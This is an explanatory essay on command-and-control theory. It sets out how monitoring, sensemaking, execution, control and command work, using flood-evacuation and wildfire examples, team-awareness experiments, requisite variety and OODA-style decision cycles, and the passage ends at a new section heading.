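There is a stronger case for separating monitoring from control than for merging them, provided that monitoring means only collecting and passing on information. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "monitoring and assessing", which joins two jobs. Anyone can count the people coming off the island, and the count is useful to everybody. Judging that 40 is too few requires knowing the purpose and the plan, and this judgement belongs to control. Merging the two functions does little harm while things go well, but after a failure, the team could not tell from a finding that "control failed" whether to replace the gauge or retrain the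 officer.

It is still unclear whether filtering belongs to monitoring or sensemaking. A screen usually shows less than the sensors collect, and whoever decides what to leave out has judged what matters. If sensemaking begins only when a person perceives the information, an automatic filter is part of monitoring. Under the 2017 division, selecting relevant data is sensemaking, whether a person or a machine does it. The question matters more when a machine chooses its own sources of information, because no person has decided what the headquarters will not see. It hardly matters for an alarm that rings when the river reaches four metres, because a person chose that threshold and can answer for it.

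## Sensemaking and execution: from information to decision to action

At four o'clock an officer in the rescue headquarters sees on the screen that the river has passed the danger mark. Sensemaking starts here, when someone perceives the available information, and ends just before anyone acts. It includes working out what the reading means for the jetty and choosing to move the remaining boats to the beach, but landing them there is execution.

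### From a reading to a decision

Kott and Alberts divide sensemaking into obtaining relevant data, understanding the situation, predicting and deciding. People move back and forth between these activities. For example, an officer who cannot predict how long a jetty will last has to go back and look for more data.

To obtain data, people have to know what information exists and how to get it. According to Kott and Alberts, people with too much information tend to rely on sources they know and trust, and to prefer reports that fit what they already believe. The officer may keep calling the boat crews and never think of the water company, which controls a sluice upstream.

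Awareness combines current information with earlier knowledge. Alberts and Hayes distinguish four levels of awareness: entities, relationships, patterns and implications. On the island, the entities are six boats and a jetty. Five of the boats are waiting for the sixth to unload, which is a relationship. The queue has grown every hour since noon, which is a pattern. The implication is that the boats will not finish by nightfall.

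Understanding adds cause, effect and timing. An officer who knows that rain in the hills raises the river at the island about three hours later understands something about the river, even without knowing how much rain has fallen.

Alberts and Hayes write early on that people can understand something without being able to predict it, and later that understanding a situation requires being able to predict how events are likely to unfold. These statements seem contradictory, but they are compatible if they refer to different kinds of prediction. To forecast the height of the river at six o'clock, the officer needs actual values, such as the rainfall at three. Without them, the officer can still say that the river will either stay below the deck of the jetty or cover it, and that the next reading from upstream will make one of these more likely. In practice, Alberts and Hayes expect prediction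 to provide only a few futures that differ in ways that matter, with signs to watch for. Kott and Alberts repeat this point almost word for word.

The last step is the decision, which may be simple or complex. A simple decision applies an existing rule. Somebody has already listed the options and worked out which is best in each set of circumstances, so the decision maker needs only the values the rule mentions. If helicopters may not fly in winds above 40 knots, an officer who knows the wind is 45 knots knows enough to ground them.

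In a complex decision, somebody has to think of the options before anyone can assess them. Say the river covers the jetty at half past four, the beach is getting narrower, and no rule applies. The team could borrow fishing boats from the next village, or move people to the school roof and fetch them in the morning. Nobody had listed either option in advance. Noticing that a decision is needed takes much less knowledge than making it, so a headquarters may recognise the problem long before it has a solution.

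Some decisions fit neither description well. Gary Klein, a psychologist who interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s, found that they seldom compared options side by side, even at difficult fires. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of something that usually worked, imagined doing it, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. They had no written rule to follow, but they could draw an option from experience almost as quickly as from a rule. Alberts and Hayes allow for such "naturalistic" decisions and recommend that researchers record how people decided as well as what they decided.

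### Weick, Klein and Endsley

Alberts and Hayes chose to treat the decision as the final step of sensemaking. Other writers on the subject mostly leave it out. Even the definition that Alberts and Hayes cite in a footnote, from the Californian research centre PARC, describes sensemaking as creating an understanding so that people can act in an informed way.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick popularised the term with *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995). In his account, people mostly make sense of events afterwards, and they look for an explanation plausible enough to proceed with, whether or not it is accurate. They also act to find out what is happening, which changes the situation they are trying to understand. A coordinator who sends a boat to find out whether boats can land on the beach may also draw a crowd there. Weick thus includes action in sensemaking, whereas Alberts and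 Hayes exclude it, and he is less interested in the moment of choice.

Klein and his colleagues published their data/frame theory of sensemaking in 2006. A frame is an explanatory structure such as a story, a map or a plan. People fit data into a frame, but the frame also determines what they treat as data. An officer who thinks the evacuation is slow because the crews are tired will ask how long they have been working, while one who suspects the jetty is causing the delay will count the boats in the queue. Alberts and Hayes mention mental models and perceptual filters, but data/frame theory describes more fully how people question and replace a frame that no longer fits.

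In 1995, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. She treats awareness as a state and calls the process that produces it "situation assessment". *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness*, a Center for Naval Analyses report (Perla, Markowitz et al., 2000), uses a version with a fourth element, predicting how various actions will affect one's goals. This is close to deciding but still separate from it, since a pilot can foresee the effects of every option and choose a bad one.

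| Account | Main subject | What it adds | Place of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weick's sensemaking | How people in organisations explain events | Acting to find out, and the way this changes the situation | Secondary |
| Klein's data/frame theory | How people fit data to an explanation | How they question and replace the explanation | Outside, though the purpose is to act well |
| Endsley's situation awareness | What somebody knows at a given moment | Levels that a researcher can test separately | Outside, as the next step |
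| Sensemaking in the 2006 C2 model | How an organisation gets from information to action | The decision itself | Inside, as the last step |

Including the decision in sensemaking suits a model of command and control, because execution needs a decision to carry out. But "sensemaking failed" could then mean either that the officer misread the river or that the officer read it correctly and chose badly. A new display might help with a misreading but not with a bad choice. Alberts and Hayes reduce this ambiguity by measuring awareness, understanding and decisions separately.

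### Recognising patterns and remembering items

Experts and beginners can look at the same display and see different things. Alberts and Hayes illustrate this with an experiment that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973. A chess master, a good amateur and a beginner looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

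The master's advantage therefore came from knowing many configurations, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering several pieces as one familiar group, rather than from a better memory in general. Alberts and Hayes overstate the result slightly when they write that experts can usually recreate the whole board, since the master needed more than one look to do that. When Simon and Fernand Gobet pooled a number of experiments in 1996, they found that stronger players kept a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

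Counting the items a headquarters officer can recall is a poor test of what the officer has understood. Alberts and Hayes would test awareness of relationships, patterns and inferences as well as recall. They report that in an experiment with battlefield displays, nobody could recall more than about a third of the items shown, yet some participants understood the situation from its patterns. They attribute this finding to work with SCUDHunt, an online game in which teams search for missile launchers. The published SCUDHunt scores from 2000 measure agreement between players, not recall, so they can't be used to check the figure.

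A commander usually has reports on only some of the things that matter and has to fill in the rest. Experience helps with this, and it also helps people notice when something expected is missing. But filling in gaps without realising it is a common source of error. An officer who has seen many floods may assume that the water will fall by evening because it always has, and fail to ask whether somebody has opened the sluice.

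### When well-informed people lack shared awareness

A group can lack shared awareness even when every member is well informed. The boat crews may know exactly how many people are on the beach, and the helicopter crew how many are on the school roof, but neither knows the other's count. The crews may also interpret the same facts differently. If everyone's screen lists 30 names at the clinic, one crew may think those people are still waiting and another that they have already been rescued.

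Perla and colleagues define shared situational awareness as the overlap between what the members of a team believe about the situation. They built the game SCUDHunt to measure it. Three launchers stood on random squares of a five-by-five grid. Each of four players controlled different sensors, such as a satellite, a drone or a spy, and saw only the results from those sensors, some of which were false. At the end of each of five turns, every player separately named the squares most likely to hold a launcher.

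The researchers divided the total number of squares named by the number of different squares among them. If four players each name three squares and together name six different ones, the score is 12/6 = 2. Complete agreement gives 4 and no overlap gives 1, although four players who each picked three squares at random would average about 1.2.

Six teams played six games each. In some games the players could talk by text or telephone, in some they could see a shared map of all the search results, and in others they had both or neither. Each team played under these conditions in a different order, so that practice would not favour any one condition. The average scores were as follows.

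| Communication | No shared map | Shared map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 2.43 |
| Text chat | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Voice | 2.40 | 2.59 |

Either talking or a shared map raised agreement by about a point, and adding the other raised it only a little more. The difference between text and voice was too small to be meaningful, at least in a game without time pressure. One of the six teams hardly benefited from the tools. It scored 1.36 in both games in which its players could see the map and talk, the same as the average for teams with neither.

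The score measures agreement, so a team can score well while agreeing on the wrong squares. Perla and colleagues recorded the players' accuracy but had no time to analyse it. They wondered whether a strong personality had sometimes led a whole team astray. SCUDHunt also differs from the chess experiment because its launchers were placed at random, leaving no pattern for an expert to recognise. Players could still learn how their teammates behaved. After five games, one player remarked that knowing where a colleague would start searching had reduced the team's need to communicate.

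An older experiment did measure accuracy. In *Estimating Situational Awareness Parameters for Net Centric Warfare from Experiments*, Hiniker (2005) reanalysed simulated sea battles in which three teams defended oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. Each team consisted of a retired admiral or general and two ship captains. In half the battles they had a common operational picture, a single map fed by every sensor. In the other half, each captain saw only what his own ship detected, the senior officer saw only the satellite picture, and they shared the rest by voice. At intervals, each officer marked the ships and aircraft that mattered most at that moment.

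With the common picture, which put everything on one map, the officers correctly marked 58 per cent of them on average, compared with 53 per cent without it, a significant but small improvement. Awareness also rose by roughly two and a half percentage points for each hour a team spent together, so a little under two hours together raised it about as much as the common picture did. But the officers were also getting used to the simulator, and Hiniker's data cannot separate that effect from the effect of time together. The result still fits the common observation, which Alberts and Hayes also report, that teams whose members first meet on the way to an operation take time to become effective, even if each member is well trained.

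Saner (2009) found that people shared more awareness the further they were from the organisation's hub. A coordinator at the centre who hears from everybody may therefore be wrong to assume that everybody else has the same view of events.

### Execution and synchronisation

For Kott and Alberts, execution includes taking physical action, giving orders to subordinates, arranging actions in time and space, and resolving conflicts over resources. For example, two crews that need the same fuel truck may decide who gets it based on the purpose of the operation, or they may agree that one crew takes it now and the other has it for the rest of the day.

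Alberts and Hayes judge execution by how well people perform each task, how well they synchronise the tasks, and how well they cope when circumstances change. They use two old military expressions to separate failures of sensemaking from failures of execution. The "fog of war" is a lack of understanding, and the "friction of war" is imperfect execution. Better understanding can improve execution. For example, a unit that knows there is no enemy along its route can move faster with the same vehicles.

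Synchronising actions means arranging them in time and space so that they help each other, or at least do not interfere with each other. "Space" includes all four domains. Radio instructions to go to the beach must be synchronised with the boats, even though the instructions affect what people know and the boats affect where they are.

Two actions can be unrelated, conflict with each other or reinforce each other. In the evacuation, a boat crew collects people from the beach, a helicopter crew flies out stretcher patients, and a road crew clears the road from the mainland landing stage. The road crew's work reinforces the boat crew's, because people who can leave the landing stage make room for the next boatload. The helicopter flies straight to a hospital, so its flights are unrelated to the road crew's work. They conflict with the boat crew's work, though, because the helicopter picks up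 its patients on the beach and the boats have to keep clear for ten minutes whenever it lands.

Without interference, the boats would move 40 people an hour and the helicopter would move six, two on each of three flights. If both use the beach, the boats lose half of every hour and the total drops to 26. If the helicopter lands on the school field instead, the total is 46. The boats have also been carrying some stretcher patients, who are slow to load. If the helicopter takes all of these, the boats might carry 50 other passengers an hour, for a total of 56. Alberts and Hayes describe deconfliction, which here raises the total from 26 to 46, as the focus of traditional C2. The networked approaches they favour aim for synergy, which here raises it further to 56.

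They propose to measure synchronisation with a function that combines the relationships among all the actions over time. A crude version would score each pair of units +1 if they reinforce each other, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they conflict. The first arrangement above would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as three unrelated units, even though the conflict on the beach removes 20 places an hour. A useful measure would have to weight each relationship by its effect and account for timing, since clearing the road at five o'clock does little for people who landed at two.

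### Self-synchronisation

A coordinator could have ordered the helicopter to take all the stretcher patients, but in self-synchronisation the crews arrange this themselves. The helicopter crew sees the boats struggling with stretcher patients and starts to collect those patients. The boat crews notice and leave the rest for the helicopter.

Alberts and Hayes call this the "magic" of network-centric warfare, which they summarise as achieving shared awareness and then using it to achieve more self-synchronisation. To synchronise themselves, the participants need enough training and must understand each other's capabilities and habits as well as the situation. The boat crews can leave the stretchers behind only if they know that the helicopter can carry them and trust its crew to come back. The crews also need the authority to change their own tasks.

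Shared awareness alone can even cause a conflict. Two helicopter crews with the same map, on which one roof is clearly the most urgent, will both fly to that roof if they reason correctly. They need a further rule or habit to divide the work, such as sending the nearer helicopter. The SCUDHunt player who could predict where a colleague would search had learned such a habit.

Alberts and Hayes make a similar point about Admiral Nelson at the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, whose flexible plan they contrast with the inflexible plans of the Egyptian army in the 1973 war against Israel. But they add that Nelson's approach would probably have failed without the knowledge and training his captains shared. SCUDHunt tested only the first step, whether tools increase shared awareness. Testing whether organisations that coordinate themselves also achieve more requires experiments on whole organisations.

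### A "quite arbitrary" boundary

Execution takes time, and people make decisions throughout. A skipper ordered to land at the beach picks a course around floating debris, waits for a family coming down the path, and turns back when the fuel runs low. Alberts and Hayes admit that separating decisions from execution is "quite arbitrary".

Alberts and Hayes separate sensemaking from execution because earlier studies tended to look at the decisions of one commander or headquarters and to treat nearly all others as part of execution. A person's rank therefore determined what counted as a decision. This makes it hard to compare a force in which headquarters chooses the landing place with one in which each skipper does, because the same choice is a decision in the first force and execution in the second. Alberts and Hayes count it as a decision in both and judge it by the same criteria.

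This is a good reason for the separation, but the separation is hard to maintain in practice. Alberts and Hayes concede that decisions are usually harder to observe than actions, so researchers will mostly use the quality of execution as a stand-in for the quality of decisions. Their objection to using the quality of information as a stand-in for awareness applies here too. A boat may arrive late because the skipper chose a bad route or because the engine failed on a good one. To tell which happened, a researcher would need a record of what the skipper knew and intended, which is easier to get in an experiment than during a flood.

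The separation of sensemaking from execution also becomes absurd if taken too far. If every turn of the steering wheel is a decision and every decision is sensemaking, execution covers little more than the running of the engine. Kott and Alberts avoid this by including coordination in execution, but crews bargaining over a fuel truck are plainly making decisions. In the 2006 scheme, their agreement would be part of collective sensemaking, and only the use of the truck would be execution.

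The functions recur at every level of an organisation, so the most practical way to separate sensemaking from execution is to choose a level first. For the headquarters, landing boats at the beach is execution. Inside the boat, the skipper has a purpose, watches the water, chooses a course and steers. A study of how the headquarters performed can treat all of this as execution, but a study of the skipper has to distinguish the sensemaking from the execution within it. People often disagree about whether a choice is sensemaking or execution because they are mixing the two levels.

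### Why planning belongs to sensemaking

Armies have traditionally separated planning from execution. One staff writes the plan, and other people carry it out once it is finished. Alberts and Hayes consider this "a particularly poor way" of thinking about missions because it separates the two activities in time and gives them to different parts of the organisation. They place planning inside sensemaking, since people who plan are interpreting a situation, imagining how it might develop and choosing what to do. This work continues after execution begins.

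The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and Dwight Eisenhower found plans useless but planning indispensable. On this view, a plan can be a pattern of action that participants hold in their heads and keep adjusting to what they find, so planning need not produce a document.

Written plans are still useful because they can turn complex decisions into simple ones. Traditional plans contain "branches and sequels", which are alternative tasks and schedules for circumstances that people can recognise when they arise. For example, if someone writes at noon that all boats will go to the beach if the jetty floods, the decision is simple when the jetty floods at half past four. Like the thermostat's rule, the instruction covers only events that somebody foresaw, so it would not help if the beach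 had unexpectedly flooded too.

Planning is only partly sensemaking. In their 2007 CCRP book, Alberts and Hayes describe planning as creating the conditions for synchronising actions and effects, and treat it as practically inseparable from command and control. Under their definitions, creating conditions is largely a function of command. Planning the evacuation means choosing actions, such as landing at the beach, but also assigning roles, setting limits and dividing up the fuel. It seems more accurate to treat the choice of actions as sensemaking and the rest as command, even when the same people decide both together.

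How much planning and execution should overlap probably depends on how much notice each task requires. A skipper can change the landing place within a minute, but a hospital that needs two hours to call in surgeons has to know the expected number of patients well before they arrive. It cannot get that number from a plan that exists only in the rescuers' heads.

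## Why a changing environment is said to need all five functions

Kott and Alberts claim that an organisation in a complex, dynamic environment must perform all five functions to create the effects it wants. If nothing on the flooded island had changed after noon, the rescue team could have counted the people once, made one plan and carried it out. Kott and Alberts do not argue for their claim, but their article and the 2006 book contain the premises for an argument.

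### Four premises

The most obvious premise is that the situation changes, both by itself and because of what people do. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his co-author Allard included this in their 1991 definition of a dynamic decision task. Such a task requires a series of decisions that depend on one another, and people have to make them when events demand it. A wildfire, for example, spreads with the wind and stops where crews have dug a line in its path. A noon report soon goes out of date, so monitoring has to continue. A plan that suited the fire at noon may not suit it at three, so somebody has to exercise control by comparing the plan with the current fire and making adjustments.

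Information about the situation is also late and partial, so a headquarters has to use sensemaking to fill the gaps and work out what the fire is doing now and what it will be doing when the crews arrive.

When several people act, their actions also affect each other. A crew that lights a backfire to burn off vegetation ahead of the main fire can trap another crew on the same slope. Command reduces such conflicts by assigning roles and setting rules, and execution settles the remaining details of who goes where and when.

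Finally, the situation does not determine the goal. Suppose the fire threatens a village on one side and a timber plantation on the other. The wind and the dry grass determine where the fire will go, but someone has to set the intent by choosing which of the two to save and how much danger the crews should accept.

| Premise | Functions it calls for | If the environment stood still |
|---|---|---|
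| The situation changes by itself and through people's actions | Situation monitoring and control | One look would be enough, and control would only correct mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Information is late and partial | Sensemaking | A late report would still be true, but people would still have to fill gaps and decide |
| Several people's actions interact | Command (roles and rules) and execution (coordination) | Still needed, though a timetable drawn up beforehand might do |
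| The situation does not supply its own goal | Command (intent) | Still needed, but only once |

Change is therefore a reason for continued monitoring, prediction and control. But any group with a shared task needs a purpose, a division of labour and people to do the work, even when its environment is stable. So the claim that dynamic environments need all five functions is partly about organised work in general.

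### A fire that doubles every hour

Suppose a fire doubles in area every hour, and containing it takes one crew for every 10 hectares. At noon the fire chief receives a report of a 10-hectare fire. The report is two hours old, and crews take an hour to reach the fire. A chief who assumes the fire still covers 10 hectares sends one crew. But the fire has grown to 40 hectares by noon, and when the crew arrives at one o'clock, it covers 80 hectares and would take eight crews to contain.

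A chief who knows the growth rate can correct for both delays:

N = (A / 10) × 2^((a + r) / d),

where N is the number of crews, A the reported area in hectares, a the age of the report, r the time crews take to arrive, and d the doubling time. Here, N = 1 × 2³ = 8.

More frequent reports would not help a chief who does not predict. Suppose a report arrives every hour, always two hours old, and the chief raises the number of crews to what the latest report seems to require. Suppose also that having too few crews does not slow the fire at all. The crews at the fire then always match its size three hours earlier, which is an eighth of its present size. At three o'clock, four crews would face a 320-hectare fire that needs 32 crews.

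The accuracy of the prediction depends on the estimate of the growth rate. If the fire doubles every 45 minutes, it will cover 160 hectares at one o'clock and need 16 crews. If it doubles every 90 minutes, it will cover 40 hectares and need four. A chief who is unsure of the rate might therefore need anywhere from four to 16 crews. With a fresh report of 40 hectares at noon, the same two growth rates would give a range of about 63 to 101 hectares, or roughly six to ten crews. Better monitoring thus reduces the uncertainty in sensemaking, although the crews still need an hour to get there.

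The U.S. Marine Corps manual of 1996 points out that every person who passes on a report delays and distorts it a little. It suggests that commanders see critical events for themselves or send a trusted observer who reports directly to them. It also recommends relying on mutual understanding, which leaves less to transmit, and letting the person on the spot decide. The fire chief could fly over the fire, or could authorise the nearest crew leader to call out the other crews. Giving the crew leader that authority is a matter for command because it changes who decides what.

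### Taking the functions away

Suppose the chief has predicted correctly and sends eight crews. What goes wrong if one of the functions is missing?

Without monitoring, the chief would not know about the fire. If monitoring stopped after the first report, the eight crews would still set out, but nobody would learn that the wind had turned and the fire had left the valley they were driving to.

Without sensemaking, nobody would act on the report, because nobody would decide anything. If the headquarters had a fixed rule of sending one crew for every 10 hectares reported, it would send one crew.

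Without command, the crews would have no agreed purpose or division of labour. Say the forest service and the village fire brigade have eight crews each, and nobody has settled who responds to what. Both may send all eight, jamming the only road with 16 crews, or each may leave the fire to the other, so that nobody comes. Even if exactly eight crews arrive, some may defend the village and others the plantation, with too few in either place.

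Without execution, the decision to send eight crews would have no effect, and if it were executed poorly, all eight might line up on the same side of the fire.

Control is harder to remove. Suppose the wind rises at noon and the fire starts to double every half-hour. At one o'clock it covers 160 hectares, and the eight crews are half the number needed. Without control, nobody compares the new growth rate with the plan and calls for eight more. But a chief who is still making sense of the reports would probably decide to send more crews anyway. Removing control completely would mean stopping people from making new decisions, so the two functions overlap a good deal once an operation is under way.

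In this example, removing any one of the five functions causes a failure, but crews are also scarce enough that the exact number matters. A chief with 20 idle crews and only one fire could send all 20 every time and would not need to predict anything. People do something similar in experiments.

### How people cope with delays

Brehmer and his colleagues studied delays using computer simulations of forest fires. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. Dead time is the time between a decision and the start of the system's response. A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect, which in firefighting includes travelling and putting out the flames. An information delay is the time before the decision maker learns of the effect. The fire chief in the example has an information delay of two hours and a time constant of at least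 one hour.

If the fire chief has heard of no improvement by two o'clock, the crews may be stuck on the road, they may be digging without results so far, or they may have contained the fire and not yet reported it. The chief can't tell which, because in each case time passes and nothing seems to happen. Sending more crews would help in some of these cases and be a waste in others.

Brehmer and Allard (1991) studied the effects of feedback delay and task complexity, and Brehmer continued to study delays for years afterwards. Brehmer and Nählinder summarise the earlier findings in *Achieving what cannot be done*. Participants soon learned to deal with time constants by responding quickly and with many units, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Time constants may have been easier because participants could watch the units travel across the screen, whereas they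 had to infer the other delays.

Brehmer and Nählinder tested whether participants matched the number of units to the fire or just sent a lot of them. Ten students each fought 28 fires on a map of 18 by 18 squares, with eight firefighting units. Some fires started so close to the units' base that one unit could put them out. Others started five or six squares away and would need four units by the time help arrived. On average, the students sent 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost one square to each close fire, which was the best possible result. They lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, although the right orders to units waiting at the base would have kept the loss to four. The researchers think the students sent enough units to the distant fires but often to the wrong squares.

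The students also had 40 seconds before each fire started, which they used to move nearly all their units to new positions. In a second experiment, with 40 students, the researchers prevented these moves. The students performed worse and no longer distinguished between fires that needed one unit and fires that needed four.

Brehmer and Elg simplified the task. Their 46 students only had to decide whether a fire needed one unit or two, and where to send them. During 60 practice fires, the program told the students when they had made the best choice and otherwise showed them the right answer. Their choices did not change significantly over the 60 fires. They generally sent more units than necessary, a habit the researchers call "better safe than sorry".

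The participants thus relied on spare units and good starting positions instead of precise prediction. Real fire services do the same when they place stations so that an engine can reach any house within a set number of minutes. The historian Martin van Creveld, whom the Marine manual quotes, argued that an organisation with too little information can either process more of it or redesign itself and its task to need less. Spreading out the units beforehand redesigns the task.

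These results support the premise that delays are hard to handle, but they also show that people can partly do without accurate prediction if they can tolerate the waste. They provide little evidence about the need for command. The researchers gave each student a goal, and each student worked alone, so nobody had to agree on a purpose or divide up the work.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, made a more general argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses someone needs to keep an outcome steady as conditions vary. "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities.

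Suppose the wind can blow from four directions, the chief has prepared two ways of deploying the crews, and under any one deployment each wind leads to a different result. At least one deployment must then be used for two or more winds, so the four winds lead to at least two different results. Only one of these can be the result the chief wants. With four deployments, the chief may be able to save the village whichever way the wind blows. In general, D disturbances and R responses lead to at least D/R different outcomes.

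The list of functions does not cover how many alternatives an organisation has. An organisation can perform control by comparing reports with the plan and still fail because it has only one alternative. Command affects the number of alternatives. For example, a rule against backfires removes one, and letting eight crew leaders choose their own methods adds many. Monitoring matters too, because four possible deployments are of little use to a chief who cannot find out the wind direction.

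Ashby's law assumes that each disturbance needs its own response. A wide firebreak, a strip cleared of vegetation, may stop the fire in any of several winds without anyone responding. Ashby also took the desired outcome as given, so his law does not explain where intent comes from. It also does not require five separate functions. A single lookout with a wind vane and a button for each deployment would have enough variety for the four winds.

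### Does the claim exclude anything?

Kott and Alberts would be wrong if something that lacked one of the five functions still created the effects people want in a changing environment. Markets and insect colonies are the obvious candidates, since both produce order with nobody in command.

The economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945 what happens in a market when tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and manufacturers who know nothing of the cause use less of it without anyone having to order them to.

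Ants can find a short route in a similar way. Simon Goss and colleagues reported in 1989 that Argentine ants with two routes to a food source mostly end up on the shorter one. The ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the strongest scent. Those that happen to take the short route return sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants, without any ant comparing the routes. But when the short route was opened after the ants had used the long one for half an hour, most stayed on the long one. The colony had coped with a fixed situation but failed to adjust when it changed. This fits the claim rather well, since control seems to have been missing. Black garden ants can switch to the shorter route, because individual ants turn round when they are heading the wrong way.

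A defender could reply that neither case counts, because the claim concerns *desired* effects and nobody intended the overall result. That would save the claim, but only by making intent necessary by definition, regardless of the state of the environment.

Alberts and Hayes cannot easily use this reply, because they write that successful C2 does not necessarily require overlapping goals or explicit control, and that many or even all of its functions may emerge without any particular person or group performing them. On that view, a market might count as C2, because property and contract law supplies the rules, and traders watch prices, decide and trade. It lacks only a common purpose, and Alberts and Hayes accept participants who behave as if they had one.

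Any success could then seem to prove that all five functions were present, and any failure that one was missing, so no observation could count against the claim that all five are needed. An observer therefore has to look for each function separately from the result. One way to test for intent is to change the purpose. A fire service told to protect the plantation instead of the village will move its crews, but nobody can tell an ant colony to prefer the longer route.

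A team that clears a firebreak in winter may stop a fire in August, when nobody is watching or deciding anything. A defender of the claim that all five functions are needed could reasonably reply that the team performed them in winter, when it chose what to protect and predicted where fires would come from. But if functions can take place months beforehand, and can also emerge without any particular person performing them, the claim excludes very little. It means only that a purpose, some information and some action have to come from somewhere.

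A narrower, more informative claim is that people have to perform all five functions during an operation when the situation changes in ways they could not prepare for. This claim could turn out to be false. Ashby's law gives some reason to believe it, since prepared responses eventually run out, but Brehmer's students suggest that it would fail where spare resources are plentiful. A direct test would remove one function from some teams but not others and compare their performance over many different fires. Brehmer and his colleagues varied the fires and the delays instead.

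Nobody in this debate needs to claim that the functions guarantee success. Alberts and Hayes write that C2 may be necessary for success but is not sufficient. In *Modelling Command and Control in Networks*, Jensen writes of "necessary and sufficient functions", but means sufficient for C2 itself. Jensen follows Brehmer, who treats a C2 system as something people design and analyses it on three levels: its purpose (why it exists), its functions (what it has to do) and its form (the people, equipment and organisation that do it). For Brehmer, the purpose is to provide direction and coordination. A set of functions could therefore be sufficient to direct and coordinate fire crews even if the crews fail to put out the fire.

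Ants and markets matter much less on this view, because nobody designed them to direct anything. The claim becomes advice that anyone who builds a C2 system for a changing environment should provide for every function, or know why one is unnecessary. This advice is easier to defend than a general law about organisations.

### Other ways of dividing the work

If the five functions are necessary, other accounts of C2 ought to contain them under some name.

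The best-known decision cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In the Marine Corps' version, whoever goes through the loop faster than the opponent gains a growing advantage, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Even a small lead can be decisive if it is used repeatedly. Speed also matters against a wildfire, but only because the fire grows, since a fire has no decision loop for a faster opponent to disrupt.

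Boyd's own diagram is more complex than the sequence observe, orient, decide, act. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he makes orientation depend on culture, heritage, previous experience and new information. He labels the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation back to observation and directly to action, so a practised person can act without an explicit decision. According to *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), Boyd wanted people to use this shortcut as much as possible against a thinking opponent. An article in Small Wars Journal cites Brehmer's point that the diagram has so many feedback paths that it is really a model of stages with several loops.

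The cycle in the Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT) has more steps. Headquarters staff monitor the situation, make sense of it, think of possible actions and predict their results. The commander chooses an action, and the staff turn that choice into directives that set out goals, roles, resources, boundaries and schedules, as well as the contingencies in which any of these will change. According to Alberts and Hayes, the cycle has the same weakness as the fire chief's reports, because headquarters works from old information and the forces work from old guidance. Contingency plans can shorten the cycle.

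Van Creveld's list, from *Command in War* (1985), starts with collecting information on one's own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain. The next steps are assessing the situation, setting objectives, working out ways to reach them, deciding, planning, issuing orders and monitoring how people carry them out. *Meaningful human command* (2023) applies the list to weapons that follow a directive prepared in advance, and describes a team of experts doing part of the work beforehand with simulations.

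Brehmer's dynamic OODA loop combines Boyd's loop with feedback from cybernetics. People collect information, make sense of it in light of their mission, and plan. Their orders lead to activity, whose effects they then observe. Brehmer thought Boyd's loop left out the effects of action and the delays before they appear, both of which had troubled his participants.

NATO's C2 cycle consists of collecting, decision-making and effecting, arranged around a fourth function, connecting.

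| | Boyd's OODA loop | HEAT | Van Creveld | Brehmer's dynamic OODA loop | NATO's C2 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command: intent | No stage for it | Follows from a mission set outside the cycle | Setting objectives | Follows from a mission set outside the loop | Not named |
| Command: roles | No stage for them | Set in directives | Only through plans and orders | Set in orders, or part of the system's form | Not named |
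| Situation monitoring | Observe | Monitor | Collect information | Collect information | Collecting |
| Sensemaking | Orient and decide | Understand, find options, predict, decide | Assess, find options, decide | Make sense and plan | Decision-making |
| Control | Feedback to observation | Repeating the cycle, contingency plans | Monitoring how people carry out orders | Feedback from effects | Not named |
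| Execution | Act | Left to the forces outside the headquarters | Left to the forces that receive the orders | Activity that follows orders | Effecting |

All five models include some form of monitoring, sensemaking and action. This agreement is weaker evidence that these functions are necessary than it would be if the models were independent. Brehmer built on Boyd's work, and Hayes helped develop HEAT before writing the 2006 book with Alberts.

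The models differ most over command. Only van Creveld's clearly includes setting objectives. In HEAT and the dynamic OODA loop, the mission comes from someone else. That suits a headquarters in the middle of a hierarchy, but not the forest service and the village brigade, which have no common superior and must agree on a purpose themselves.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the OODA loop and NATO's cycle. It says that both describe a single decision maker's steps and leave out the limits of authority, the dealings between levels of command and the flow of information. The criticism seems right about authority but is less clearly right about information, at least for NATO's cycle, which has "connecting" at its centre. The Marine manual also notes that an organisation with many decision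 makers has many loops running at once, at different speeds. These loops do not necessarily fit together. The forest service and the brigade can each observe, orient, decide and act quickly and still send eight crews to the same fire.

Control is the other main difference. In the rival models, feedback mostly returns people to the start of the cycle, where they choose their next action. In the 2006 scheme, control can also change the conditions under which they choose. After 16 crews have jammed the road, a faster loop would help the forest service notice the jam and turn its own crews back. If the two services had agreed to share control, they could also change the rule about who responds, so that the next fire does not cause another jam.

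## How the functions are shared out among people

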